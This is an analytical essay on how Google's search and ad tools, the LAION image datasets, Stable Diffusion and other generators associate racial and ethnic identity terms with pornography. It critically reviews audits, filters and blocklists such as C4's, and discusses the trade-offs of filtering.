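Google's search engine had a related problem, but it returned pornography for a neutral phrase instead of blocking the phrase. Safiya Noble, a professor at UCLA, first searched for "black girls" in 2009. In an extract that Time published from her 2018 book *Algorithms of Oppression*, she describes a first page of results that used the same vulgar noun for Black girls four times. The adverts beside the results were often sexual too, and Google did not block explicit content from its advertising system until 2014.

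Noble wrote about the results in *Bitch* magazine in 2012. About five months later, she noticed that Google had changed its algorithm and that pornography no longer dominated the page. She does not claim that her article caused the change. Dave's Reuters report, *Google cuts racy results by 30% for searches like 'Latina teenager'*, instead places the change after a journal article Noble published in 2013.

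It is less clear how much of the problem was specific to race. Noble's students found that "white girls" returned milder results. But when she compared several groups in 2013, she concluded that in every group, including white girls, Google's results sexualised girls or presented them as products or curiosities. The word "girls" probably accounted for some of the pornography, and the racial term for more of it. The actress Natalie Morales found a cleaner comparison in 2019 while looking for pictures for a presentation. Searching for "teen" gave her pictures of ordinary teenagers, but when she added "Latina", she got only pornography.

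### What the Keyword Planner suggested

Google corrected its search results for "Black girls" years before it corrected its advertising tool, the Keyword Planner. Advertisers enter a phrase into the tool and get back related searches to place adverts beside. In July 2020, The Markup (2020), a news organisation that investigates technology companies, entered eight phrases, pairing "girls" and "boys" with Black, Latina or Latino, Asian and white.

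Entering "Black girls" returned 435 suggestions. The tool's optional filter for what Google calls "adult ideas" caught 203 of them, or 47%, but many of the other 232 also led to pornography. The reporters ran the suggested searches and counted a suggestion as pornographic if most of its results came from sites that describe themselves as pornographic. Most of the suggestions for "Latina girls" and "Asian girls" were pornographic too, and so were most of those for boys of the same groups.

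"White girls" and "White boys" returned no suggestions. The Markup interpreted this as Google's systems exempting white people from any sexual association. The empty lists look more like the result of a block that someone had already put in place, because a tool with no pornographic associations for "White girls" should still have suggested clothes, books or names. Google never explained them. The experiment also lacks a baseline, since there is no way to tell how much pornography the tool would have suggested for "girls" without a racial term, or for "White girls" if it had treated that phrase like the others.

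Google told The Markup that its filters had not worked as intended and that it had removed the terms. The tool then appeared to return nothing for any phrase combining a race or ethnicity with "girls" or "boys", including "Black girls" and "White girls".

The suggestions themselves most plausibly came from learned associations, since no one would write hundreds of them by hand. Google's spokesperson agreed that its products can absorb biases from the web. LaToya Shambo, who runs the marketing firm Black Girl Digital, argued that pornography companies had produced more material matching "Black girls" than anyone writing for young Black women had. Noble answered that Black communities had long been active online and that search engines failed to pick them up. Shambo's explanation implies that more ordinary pages would weaken the association, while Noble's implies that Google's systems gave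 too little weight to pages that already existed. It's unclear from The Markup's data which of them is right, because the data covers the tool's suggestions but not the material available to it.

### What a blocked phrase takes with it

The "adult ideas" filter checked each suggestion separately, so it could in principle have removed only the pornographic ones, but it missed too many. Blocking "Black girls" as an input removes every suggestion, pornographic or not, including those that an advertiser for a coding club or a hair salon could have used. The Markup had complained that the tool made it hard to reach young Black, Latino and Asian people with anything except pornography, and after the repair the tool didn't help advertisers reach them at all.

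Apple's filter also blocked harmless searches. Gizmodo noted that blocking "teen" blocked "Teen Titans", a children's cartoon, and that a child could not look up Asian-American history. Yet the filter allowed "Japanese schoolgirl", which brought up sexualised pictures. Cleaning training text with a blocklist removes ordinary pages in the same way.

Companies block terms because doing so is quick and certain to stop the embarrassing result. After Google Photos labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas in 2015, Google stopped the service from returning any image tagged as a gorilla, and the block was still in place three years later. Google also blocked terms in its YouTube advertising tool, in a case unrelated to sexual content. The Markup's *Google Blocks Advertisers from Targeting Black Lives Matter YouTube Videos* (2021) found that advertisers could not search for videos using "Black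 lives matter", although "White lives matter" returned suggestions. Google responded by blocking more phrases, including "Black excellence" and "civil rights", according to The Markup's *Citing Markup Investigation, Civil Rights Group Demands Racial Equity Audit at Google* (2021). The Markup's *How We Discovered Google's Hate Blocklist for Ad Placements on YouTube* (2021) explains that Google also made the tool give newly blocked phrases the same response as gibberish, so outsiders could no longer distinguish them from phrases with no matches.

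In its search engine, Google took the slower route of changing the ranking while leaving the phrase usable. In July 2019 it adjusted results for "lesbian", "teen" and similar queries. A Google executive quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Algorithm Tweaked To Show Less Porn* (2019) said that where a word has a non-pornographic meaning, "that interpretation is put forward". By March 2022 the company was using BERT, a language model that reads each word in the context of the others, to judge whether someone wanted explicit material. Google told Reuters that explicit results had fallen by 30% in a year for "latina teenager" and other searches related to ethnicity, sexual preference and gender. Its examples included "latina yoga instructor" and "college dorm room", though the latter names no group.

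This approach keeps the ordinary uses, and someone who wants pornography can still ask for it. It is less complete than a block, since a 30% cut leaves most of the explicit results in place. Google's own figure covers a whole group of searches, so it does not show how much the results for "latina teenager" improved.

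## What a web-scale image collection returned for identity words

Outsiders can check whether the image dataset LAION-400M links "Asian" or "Latina" with pornography, but they can't check the data behind Apple's and Google's filters because nobody outside those companies has seen it. LAION, a grassroots group that makes open datasets for AI research, released LAION-400M in September 2021 as a public alternative to the private collection OpenAI had used to train CLIP. Anyone could download the captions or search the images through a website.

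### How LAION chose the images

LAION started with pages from 2014 to 2021 in Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that regularly copies billions of web pages. It took the images that had alt text and used that text as captions. Alt text is a short description that screen-reading software can read aloud to blind users, and search engines also use it to index pictures.

Alt text often describes the picture poorly. Birhane and colleagues note that many sites leave it out, while others fill it with keywords to rank higher in searches. If a pornographic site uses a video's title as the alt text of its preview picture, any racial label in the title ends up in the caption. The researchers also found harmless pictures whose captions contained sexual keywords. A model trained on these would also learn to connect ordinary people with sexual words.

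LAION then used CLIP to measure the cosine similarity between each image and its caption, and dropped every pair below 0.3. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes nearly the same procedure for the group's next collection, which has 5.85 billion pairs. The threshold was 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for the rest, and this step removed around 90% of some 50 billion images.

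When a filter removes nine pairs out of ten, even a modest difference in pass rates can change the proportions of what remains. In an invented set of 1,000 captions with the same identity term, suppose 100 are on pornographic images. If 20% of the pornographic pairs pass the threshold and 9% of the others do, 20 pornographic and 81 ordinary pairs remain. The pornographic share has roughly doubled, from 10% to about 20%, although nobody chose to favour pornography. It would shrink if CLIP gave pornographic pairs lower scores than ordinary ones. Neither paper compares the shares before and after filtering, so the direction of the effect is unknown. Schuhmann's team acknowledges that selecting with CLIP brings the model's flaws and biases into the data.

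### What the searches returned

Besides "Asian", "Indian", "Nigerian" and "Latina", Birhane and colleagues searched the site for "Black woman" and the family words "Aunty", "Mummy", "Maa" (mother in Hindi and related languages) and "Abuela" (grandmother in Spanish). These too returned pictures from pornographic sites. Some showed sexual violence, and others were doctored photographs of famous women.

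Searches for "big" and "small", which name no group, also returned pornography, so the site evidently returned it for many kinds of query. The searches in the paper do not include "woman" or "white woman", which would have shown how much the racial word added. The team did search for "European" and "African", but discusses those results as stereotypes and does not say whether either word returned pornography. However, "Asian", "Indian" and "Nigerian" don't mention women, so a gendered word in the query can't explain the results for these words.

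A shortage of ordinary text in languages other than English may explain the results for "Maa" and "Abuela", as it may for "bhabi". Birhane and colleagues cite an audit of CCAligned, a collection of translated text from Common Crawl, in which pornography made up more than 10% of the material for 11 languages and 24% for English paired with Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya. The audit did not cover image captions, so this explanation remains a guess.

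### CLIP's part in the result

A search ranking shows which images are nearest to the query, not how common they are. The site turned each query into a vector with CLIP and displayed the images whose vectors were closest. LAION-400M has 37,769 captions containing "Latina". If 1% of them belonged to pornographic images, those images would number about 378, enough to fill several screens if CLIP placed them nearest to the word. An image could also appear without the word in its caption, because the search compared vectors rather than matching words.

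CLIP therefore influenced the results twice, first when LAION selected the pairs and again when the site ranked them. If CLIP had already learned from OpenAI's private data to associate "Latina" with pornography, the site could have returned pornography for that word even if the collection rarely paired the two. Birhane and colleagues accept that the search software may explain what they saw. They also point to a unit in one version of CLIP that responds to pornographic pictures, which suggests that OpenAI may not have removed all pornography from the training data.

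To show how CLIP's biases could affect selection, they tested two captions on a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins. The caption calling her an astronaut scored 0.28, below LAION-400M's threshold of 0.3. The one calling her a "smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" scored 0.31 and would have passed. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the second caption also mentions her smile and orange suit, which are visible in the photograph. A fair test would have changed only "astronaut" to "housewife". The result does show that the threshold can reject a true caption and accept a false one.

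### How many captions were sexual

Because of the doubt about the search software, Birhane and colleagues also checked captions containing "Latina", "Desi" or "Nun" for sexual terms. The first section gave the results for "Latina" and "Desi". LAION had separately used CLIP to tag each image as "UNLIKELY", "UNSURE" or "NSFW". The paper gives these tags for the captions that failed the word check, so the two measures can be combined. Each percentage in the table is a share of all captions containing the identity word.

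| Word | Captions | Sexual term | Sexual term, and tagged "UNSURE" or "NSFW" | Sexual term, and tagged "NSFW" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latina | 37,769 | 28% | 17.6% | 2.4% |
| Desi | 34,516 | 34% | 7.1% | 0.5% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16% | 6.8% | 1.6% |

"Desi" has the highest share by the word check, but "Latina" is well ahead when the tags are counted too. Of the "Desi" captions with a sexual term, 79% belonged to images tagged "UNLIKELY". Birhane and colleagues take this as a sign that the tags were unreliable. If they are right, the tagging fell far short of LAION's description of it as cautious and tending to flag too much.

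The word check may be just as much to blame. Its list includes "hot", which also appears inside "photo", a common word in image web addresses. The paper does not say whether the check matched only whole words. If it didn't, the counts include many ordinary photographs. Looking at a few hundred of the images would have shown which measure was wrong.

The last column supports the more cautious conclusion that, by LAION's own tags, "Latina" appeared with sexual images more than twice as often as captions in general did. At least 2.4% of the "Latina" captions belonged to images tagged "NSFW", while LAION put the share of NSFW images in the whole collection below 1%. The figure for "Desi" is too low to show any excess. CLIP produced the tags and may have over-flagged pictures of Latina women, which would inflate the "Latina" figure.

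These numbers also give a rough idea of how strongly "Latina" signals pornography. The invented example in the first section used an identity term that was 200 times likelier on a pornographic page than on an ordinary one. To get the corresponding ratio for captions, divide the odds that a "Latina" pair is sexual by the odds for the whole collection. Taking 28.2% for the first and 1% for the second gives:

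$$\frac{0.282/0.718}{0.01/0.99}\approx 39$$

Using the 2.4% instead gives about 2.5. The 39 is probably too high, because it comes from comparing a loose word check for one group with an image tag for the whole collection, and the same word check would surely have caught more than 1% of all captions.

The difference between 2.5 and 39 can determine whether a filter flags a neutral phrase. Suppose a builder trains a filter on equal numbers of sexual and ordinary pairs, and the neutral words in a phrase divide the odds by 20, as in the earlier example. With a ratio of 39, a neutral phrase containing "Latina" has a 66% probability of being sexual, so a filter with a 50% threshold flags it. With a ratio of 2.5, the probability is 11% and the phrase passes. LAION-400M shows that the association exists in training data, but not that it is strong enough to cause over-flagging.

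### The claim that 20% of "Latina" captions were explicit

*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) gives a different figure for Stable Diffusion, which was trained on parts of LAION-5B. It says that 20% of the captions for "Latina" in the training data included explicit terms. The paper mentions this in passing, in an appendix about exposed skin in generated images, and credits a Bloomberg article from October 2022. It does not give the number of captions, the list of explicit terms or the part of LAION-5B that the figure covers.

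The attribution to Bloomberg is unconfirmed, and the 20% can't be a rounded version of the 28.2% from LAION-400M. Both figures could be correct, since they concern different collections and any such count depends heavily on the word list. Until the method behind the 20% is known, the older figure is more useful because its word list, though crude, is public.

### Later audits and the fate of LAION-5B

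The 2021 audit had some effect on Google and LAION. Google had trained Imagen, an image generator, partly on LAION-400M. In a passage quoted in *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), a later audit by Birhane and others, Google's researchers said the pornography and racist slurs found in the collection informed their view that Imagen was not ready for public use. LAION responded with better tagging, using a new classifier for sexual images that Schuhmann and colleagues trained, again on top of CLIP. It tagged 3% of LAION-5B as NSFW.

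The 3% that the classifier flagged is about 175 million images. LAION left them in so that each user could decide whether to remove them, a choice with its own side effects. That figure also casts doubt on a remark in the 2021 audit that most downloadable images with alt text are pornographic. The classifier certainly missed some pornographic images, and the CLIP threshold had already changed the mix, but the classifier would have had to miss nearly all of the pornographic images for the remark to be true.

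The later audits by Birhane and her co-authors focused mainly on hate and racial stereotypes. *Into the LAIONs Den* examined hateful text in LAION-400M and in the English part of LAION-5B. A 2024 study tested models trained on the two collections and found that training on the larger collection could make stereotypes worse, for example by leading a model to label Black and Latino men as criminals. Neither result shows how many sexual captions contain a given identity term.

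LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material. In August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, which removed 2,236 suspect links. Removing so few links from billions could not noticeably change how often "Latina" or "Asian" appears with legal pornography. LAION also offered a stricter version with less sexual content overall.

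### A better way to count

In 2025 researchers produced most of what a proper count would need. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and race of nearly 200 million people in the collection's images. They then compared each group's share of the images captioned with any of 63 crime-related words with its share of all images:

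$$\Delta=\frac{\text{group's share of images with crime words}}{\text{group's share of all images}}-1$$

A value of zero means that a group appears with crime words as often as its size predicts. The value was +206% for people perceived as Middle Eastern, so they appeared about three times as often as expected. It was +51% for Black people and −22% for white people. A caption about a crime may describe a victim or a police officer, so these figures don't show how many people the captions call criminals. The paper's main analysis does not include the same calculation for sexual words, which would compare all the groups on one scale and supply the baseline that the 2021 audit lacked.

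The team also looked for the themes most typical of women and men in each racial group, and none of the themes it lists is sexual. For East Asian women they include anime and Chinese culture, and for Latina women they include nutrition and women's rights. This is only slight evidence against a sexual association, because the analysis used descriptions written by an AI model instead of the original alt text. Polite descriptions of clothes and backgrounds could easily leave out any sexual wording in the alt text.

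There is firmer evidence that models learn such patterns from captions, at least for gender. Girrbach and colleagues measured how often images captioned with each of 2,261 social roles and occupations showed women rather than men. They then measured how much closer a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M placed each word to pictures of women than to pictures of men. The first measure explained 57% to 71% of the variation in the second, depending on the test pictures. The results for Stable Diffusion were similar. The researchers could not reach a conclusion about race because too few of the captions with these words belonged to pictures of people who were not white.

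*SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2023) proposes a general method for auditing such collections and applies part of it to queer identity terms and sexualised content in LAION-400M. It distinguishes measurements taken directly from the data, such as words and web addresses, from those that depend on another model's judgement and can inherit its biases. The "Latina" count requires both kinds, because matching words alone would include innocent captions, and CLIP's tags may reflect the association under investigation. People would also have to check a sample of the images.

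Even a careful count of LAION-400M might not apply to newer generators. The training data for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is undisclosed, according to Doh and colleagues, so nobody outside the company can repeat the "Latina" count on it. The model's documentation describes filtering with NSFW classifiers and using captions written by an AI model. Such captions could weaken the association between identity words and pornography by replacing a pornographic title with a plain description of the picture, or preserve it if the captioning model had learned it too.

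## Sexual images generated from non-sexual prompts

If captions in LAION's collections link "Asian" or "Latina" with pornography, a generator trained on them may produce sexual images from non-sexual prompts that contain those words. Researchers can test this by giving a generator prompts that differ only in the identity term and counting the sexual images. The best-known tests used early versions of Stable Diffusion, which are now several generations old, but their training data was public, so researchers could compare the generated images with it.

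### The "[country] body" experiment

*Safe Latent Diffusion* tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts made of a nationality and the word "body", such as "japanese body" or "nigerian body". The study generated 100 images for each of 50 countries with the same settings, then used NudeNet, a publicly available detector, to count the images that showed exposed genitals.

On average, 35% of the images contained nudity. Japan had the highest rate, at over 75%, and "Asian" and "Japanese" produced significantly more nudity than any other ethnic or geographic term. Nudity was far more common for countries in Europe, Asia and Oceania than for those in Africa and the Americas.

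To find the source of the pattern, the researchers also retrieved the 100 images closest to the same phrase for each country from the English part of LAION-5B, which was used to train Stable Diffusion. About 90% of the images for "japanese body" showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22%. Japan, Indonesia, Thailand and India were among the five countries with the highest shares. This is good evidence that Stable Diffusion reproduced a pattern in its training data. However, the search used CLIP to find the closest images, and Stable Diffusion uses CLIP to interpret prompts, so a bias in CLIP could have raised the figures for both the retrieved and the generated images.

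The word "body" means the prompt is not entirely neutral. *Safe Latent Diffusion* calls the wording ambiguous and says the team chose it to expose the model's biases. A web search for such a phrase might reasonably return charts that compare average bodies using lightly dressed people, and the American prompt did produce pictures of that kind. The 35% average is therefore weak evidence of how often the model would show someone undressed in an ordinary scene.

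The difference between countries is more informative, because every prompt contained "body". Going from 35% to 75% multiplies the odds of nudity by about 5.6. If an everyday prompt, such as one for a person cooking dinner, produced nudity 0.5% of the time, and adding "Japanese" multiplied the odds by the same factor, the rate would rise to 2.7%. That would still be a real disparity, but far smaller than the 75% people remember from this experiment suggests. The experiment did not test prompts without "body", and the factor might be different in them, since "Japanese" and "body" may appear together on pornographic pages more than either word alone would suggest.

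### Portraits of women from different countries

Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, used a much more neutral prompt, "a front-facing photo of a woman from" a named country. They were studying what Stable Diffusion 2.1 draws when asked for "a person", and generated 50 images for each of 136 prompts covering 27 countries, six continents and several genders. They noticed the sexual content only because the program's filter kept replacing pictures of women from certain countries with black squares.

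They then used a detector to score each image in five categories, including "sexy" (sexually explicit but not pornographic) and "neutral". The table gives average scores, not shares of images.

| Woman from | "Sexy" | "Neutral" |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Colombia | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Peru | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Mexico | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| India | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| USA | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Egypt | 0.28 | 0.64 |
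| UK | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Ethiopia | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Japan | 0.13 | 0.90 |

The pictures of American and European women were mostly headshots, while those of Latin American, Mexican, Indian and Egyptian women emphasised breasts and hips.

Ghosh and Caliskan's results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that the model sexualises women of colour. The four highest scores are for Latin American countries (counting Mexico), and these are the only countries where "sexy" exceeds "neutral", the paper's own test for an NSFW image. India scores slightly above the United States and Egypt slightly below it. Ethiopia and Japan score lower than the United Kingdom.

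The exact scores are also doubtful. The paper describes them as probabilities, which can't add up to more than 1 if the five categories exclude one another, but Colombia's two scores add up to 1.24. The British "sexy" score is 0.16 in the table and 0.11 in the text. Small errors could explain the gap between India and the United States, but not the one between Venezuela and Japan.

Japan ranked first in one experiment but last among the countries in this table. The two experiments used different versions of Stable Diffusion and measured different things. Version 2 had a new text encoder, and its developers had filtered sexual material out of the training images. *Safe Latent Diffusion* repeated the "body" test on version 2.0 and found that average nudity fell from about a third to 12%. NudeNet counted only exposed genitals, while the other study's detector responded to suggestive pictures.

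The wording may matter most for the question of pornographic labels. The first experiment used adjectives such as "Japanese", as pornographic sites do. Ghosh and Caliskan wrote "from Japan" and "from Asia", avoiding "an Asian person" because it could refer to ethnicity. If the generator had learned an association with the labels, "a Japanese woman" would produce more sexual pictures than "a woman from Japan". None of these studies compared the two phrases on the same model, although the experiment would be easy to run.

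The results for Venezuela and Colombia show that a generator can sexualise a group without any such label in the prompt. Stable Diffusion may associate these countries with "Latina" and the word's pornographic uses. It may also have learned from beauty pageants, swimwear adverts and other suggestive but non-pornographic pictures. The second source seems at least as likely, because filtering version 2's training data would have removed more of the pornography than of the swimwear.

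### How much is gender alone

In the same experiment, prompts for men averaged 0.04 on the "sexy" scale and prompts for women averaged 0.26. That gap is larger than the gap between most countries outside Latin America.

Wolfe and colleagues found a gender gap in images generated from prompts that gave only an age and a gender. They used two generators, Stable Diffusion and VQGAN-CLIP, to make 100 images for each prompt describing a teenage girl or boy. A detector from the same software library that Ghosh and Caliskan used classed up to 42% of Stable Diffusion's images of girls as sexual, and up to 73% of VQGAN-CLIP's. The rate for boys never exceeded 9% with either generator.

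VQGAN-CLIP is outdated, but its design makes the result easier to interpret. It repeatedly adjusts an image until CLIP scores it as close to the prompt. Its image generator was trained on ImageNet, a labelled research dataset, so the link between "girl" and sexual imagery most likely came from CLIP. This is the clearest case in these studies of an association in CLIP leading to sexual images.

A biased detector could have produced the gap by flagging girls too readily. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 200 of VQGAN-CLIP's pictures of 18-year-olds before seeing the detector's results. Their labels agreed well with the detector's, and both researchers judged more of the pictures sexual than it did. Ghosh and Caliskan cite this check to defend their own figures, but it supports those figures less well. The check did not compare nationalities, and a detector that misses many sexual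 pictures overall can still score one nationality too high.

Much of the sexualisation in generated images is unrelated to race, so a test of the prompt "a Latina woman" needs "a woman" as its baseline.

### Newer generators and the models that steer them

The gender gap was still there when researchers tested newer open models. In a January 2026 study, Doh and colleagues generated 26,400 images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium. Their prompts combined a race (Asian, Black or White), a gender and an attribute such as "intelligent" or "unhappy", with 200 images for each combination. An NSFW detector flagged images of women more often than images of men in both versions. The images of women also showed more skin around the neck, shoulders and chest, whatever the attribute.

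The paper also charts the detection rates by race, but its discussion compares only women with men. It reports a racial pattern in a related score, which is positive when a face resembles the model's "attractive" faces more than its "unattractive" ones. According to CLIP, Asian women were the only group in version 2.1 whose faces leaned significantly towards "attractive" when the prompt included no attribute. In version 3.5 all three groups of women did, and the effect was strongest for White women (0.021, against 0.006 for Black women and 0.003 for Asian women). These differences are tiny, and the score doesn't measure sexual content, but they suggest that a racial pattern in one version may not appear in the next.

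Sexual content can also enter after the generator has finished its training. Many developers use reward models, which score images for qualities such as beauty or fidelity to the prompt, and steer the generator towards higher scores. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested in April 2026 whether this steering changes how generators depict people. They used a method that leaves the generator and the prompt alone and adjusts only the random noise from which a picture starts:

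$$\varepsilon^{*}=\arg\max_{\varepsilon} R\big(G(\varepsilon,p),\,p\big)$$

Here *G* is the generator, *p* is the prompt and *ε* is the starting noise, so *G(ε, p)* is the finished picture and *R* is its reward. The method changes *ε* step by step to raise *R*. If the pictures become more sexual, the reward model must assign higher rewards to sexual content or to something that accompanies it.

Some of the prompts were neutral identity descriptions, such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". Steering with PickScore, a popular reward model, raised the share of pictures that a classifier rated as at all NSFW by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Exposed skin increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. In some examples, the woman's clothes gradually disappeared while the prompt stayed the same.

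Pornographic web pages may have little to do with this increase. PickScore's developers started from a CLIP-based model, which could have brought in associations from the web. They then trained it on the choices of anonymous users, who typed prompts into a web app and picked the picture they preferred. If many users preferred pictures of sexualised women, PickScore learned that preference, and the cause would be biased labels. The experiment does not separate these two causes, but retraining PickScore without the sexual pictures in its data would help.

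The main results on sexual content compare women with men, but not racial groups, even though the prompts named races. In a separate test of race in the same paper, the researchers found starting noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman from the prompt "a photo of a doctor", and then steered the picture towards a higher reward. Of the people who did not look White at the start, 76.1% looked White after steering with a reward model called ImageReward, and 89.2% did with another, HPS. This steering could hide racial sexualisation in prompts that don't specify race, because fewer of the people pictured would belong to the affected groups.

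### Evidence that points the other way

*When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (Schneider and Hagendorff, 2024) tested ten widely downloaded Stable Diffusion models and found that the people in sexual images were predominantly White or Asian. An automatic classifier labelled 41.1% of the people in these images White and 7.93% Black. It labelled 12.36% of the people in all the images Black, and about a quarter of those in scenes of gang violence.

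These prompts asked for nudity or sex and left only the race open. The study therefore shows which race the models depict when a user asks for a sexual picture. The suspicion about identity terms is about how often the models produce a sexual picture when a user names a race, and the two can differ greatly. If a hypothetical collection had 90,000 pictures of White women, 900 of them sexual, and 1,000 pictures of Latina women, 100 of them sexual, White women would appear in 90% of the sexual pictures, yet a picture of a Latina woman would be ten times as likely to be sexual. The predominance of White people in the study would also be expected if pornography usually leaves whiteness unlabelled, because a sexual prompt without a racial word would then produce mostly pictures of White people.

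The low figure for Black people is harder to dismiss because it agrees with the other experiments. Prompts naming African nationalities produced relatively little nudity in the "body" test, and women from Ethiopia had one of the lowest scores in the portrait test. Pornographic sites also use "Black" and "ebony" as labels, so these results do not fit the idea that every racialized sexual category makes a generator sexualise that group. However, the two nationality tests did not use the word "Black", which might affect a generator differently from the name of an African country. None of the experiments included a prompt for "an interracial couple".

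*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) challenges the idea that generators sexualise women by default. The researchers generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, a model trained only on images marked as safe. The prompts described a man, a woman or a non-binary person with a flattering, unflattering or neutral physical trait. Sixty women and non-binary people in the UK rated 1,200 of the pictures on a scale from 1 (safe for work) to 6 (not safe).

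About 22% of the ratings fell in the upper half of the scale, so plenty of sexual content remained despite filtering and several years of development. But the paper reports that women with neutral traits received significantly lower ratings than several other groups, including women with unflattering traits (by about 0.5 points) and men with flattering ones (by about 0.6). If this is right, a plain description of a woman is among the safer prompts for these newer models, and the words used to describe her matter more than her gender.

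The direction of that result may be wrong. Dinkar and colleagues calculated the gaps with a function from statsmodels, a standard statistics package, that normally subtracts the first group's average from the second's. If the published table follows that convention, women with neutral traits received the *higher* ratings. That would also remove another oddity in the paper, which reports that women with flattering traits looked more "exaggeratedly ugly" than women with neutral ones. But the researchers may have reversed the signs before publishing, and the original ratings would show which reading is correct.

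The study did not vary race, but some of the traits that a language model had classed as unflattering, such as "a wide nose" and "frizzy hair", are more common in some racial groups than in others. The paper reports that unflattering traits made pictures more sexual for every gender. If that holds, a generator could sexualise some groups more than others when prompts describe their features, even without any identity term. This also depends on the direction of the gaps.

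### Innocent requests and correctly blocked pictures

In Ghosh and Caliskan's study, Stable Diffusion's output filter replaced 17 of the 150 pictures generated for Colombia, Venezuela and Peru (11%) with black squares. At that rate, someone who asked for four portraits of a woman from one of these countries would have a 38% chance of losing at least one. The prompts contained nothing sexual, but the program displayed the message "Try again with a different prompt and/or seed."

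Nobody saw the 17 pictures, so some may have been harmless, but the high "sexy" scores of the pictures that got through the filter suggest that many of the 17 were not. Even if the filter judged every picture correctly, it refused innocent requests, mostly those about certain groups.

The share of requests that a filter blocks depends on both the generator and the filter:

$$B=g\,t+(1-g)\,f$$

Here *g* is the share of pictures that come out sexual, *t* is the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* is its false positive rate. Suppose a hypothetical filter catches 90% of sexual pictures and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, whichever group they show. If the generator makes 10% of its pictures of Latina teachers sexual and 1% of its pictures of White teachers, the filter blocks 10.8% of the first group and 2.9% of the second. This nearly fourfold difference comes entirely from the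 generator, since the filter's error rates are the same for both groups.

Improving the filter doesn't close the gap. If it never flagged a harmless picture, it would still block 9% of the pictures of Latina teachers and 0.9% of those of White teachers. Both rates would be lower than before, but the ratio between them would grow from about four to ten. Only a lower *g* for the Latina teachers would bring the rates together.

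Filtering prompts for offensive language would not help either. *Safe Latent Diffusion* collected 4,703 real prompts that were likely to produce inappropriate images, and an automatic tool rated only 1.5% of them as toxic. Stable Diffusion still produced inappropriate images from these prompts 39% of the time.

The team's own remedy, which gives the paper its name, acts while the picture is forming. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a prediction of what is noise and what is picture. The method makes this prediction three times: without any text (*ε₀*), with the user's prompt (*εₚ*), and with a list of unwanted concepts that includes "sexual" and "nudity" (*εₛ*). It then combines them:

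$$\tilde{\varepsilon}=\varepsilon_0+s\big[(\varepsilon_p-\varepsilon_0)-\mu(\varepsilon_s-\varepsilon_0)\big]$$

The first difference moves the picture towards the prompt, and the second moves it away from the unwanted concepts. The number *s* sets the overall strength. The factor *μ* is zero wherever the prompt isn't moving the picture towards those concepts, so a harmless picture should change little.

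In the "body" test, a strong setting reduced nudity for Japan from over 75% to 12%, and the average to 9.25%. The user gets a picture instead of a black square. The gap between countries shrinks but doesn't close, and the countries with the most nudity before the change still tended to have the most afterwards (rank correlation 0.52). Ghosh and Caliskan tried the method informally on their own worst prompts, and the "sexy" scores fell from between 0.6 and 0.8 to between 0.4 and 0.5, still more than twice the score for a woman from the UK. A milder setting tends to turn a nude into someone in a bikini, which an output filter may let through even though the user asked only for a portrait.

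## What happens when sexual material is filtered out of training data

If models learn from pornographic pages to link "Latina" or "Asian" with sex, removing those pages before training should weaken the link. Filtering is the obvious remedy and the nearest thing to a causal test. In one encouraging result, Stable Diffusion generated much less nudity for the "[country] body" prompts after its developers filtered sexual images out of the training data, although they changed the text encoder at the same time.

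Filters also remove harmless material. If a filter removes many of the ordinary pages that mention a group, the remaining pages may be no more balanced than before.

### The word list behind C4

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web text taken from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Its builders dropped every page containing any word on a public blocklist written to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs. The language model T5's vocabulary comes from the cleaned text, so it has no entry for "sex", and the model splits the word into "s" and "ex".

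Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 without its blocklist and compared the two versions. The blocklist had removed 8% of the pages, reducing the collection from 395 million to 365 million, but 21% of the text. The removed pages were therefore, on average, more than three times as long as the others. A long page is more likely to contain a listed word, so this kind of filter disproportionately removes long articles, whatever their subject.

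The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, which held 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care.

To find out which identity terms the blocklist affected most, they used pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}=\log\frac{p(\text{term, removed})}{p(\text{term})\,p(\text{removed})}$$

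The fraction makes the same comparison with chance that Mazières and colleagues made for pairs of pornographic labels. If the blocklist removes 8% of all pages but 16% of the pages with a given term, the fraction is 2 and its logarithm is positive. Of the 22 sets of terms, those for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", scored highest. Racial and ethnic terms, including the words that pornographic sites use for race, scored lower.

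Dodge and colleagues also read a random sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual, and several were about subjects such as same-sex marriage. With so few pages, either figure could be off by more than ten percentage points. Most of the removed pages in the sample were still sexual or offensive, so the filter was more accurate on these pages than the 31% figure for all removed pages might suggest.

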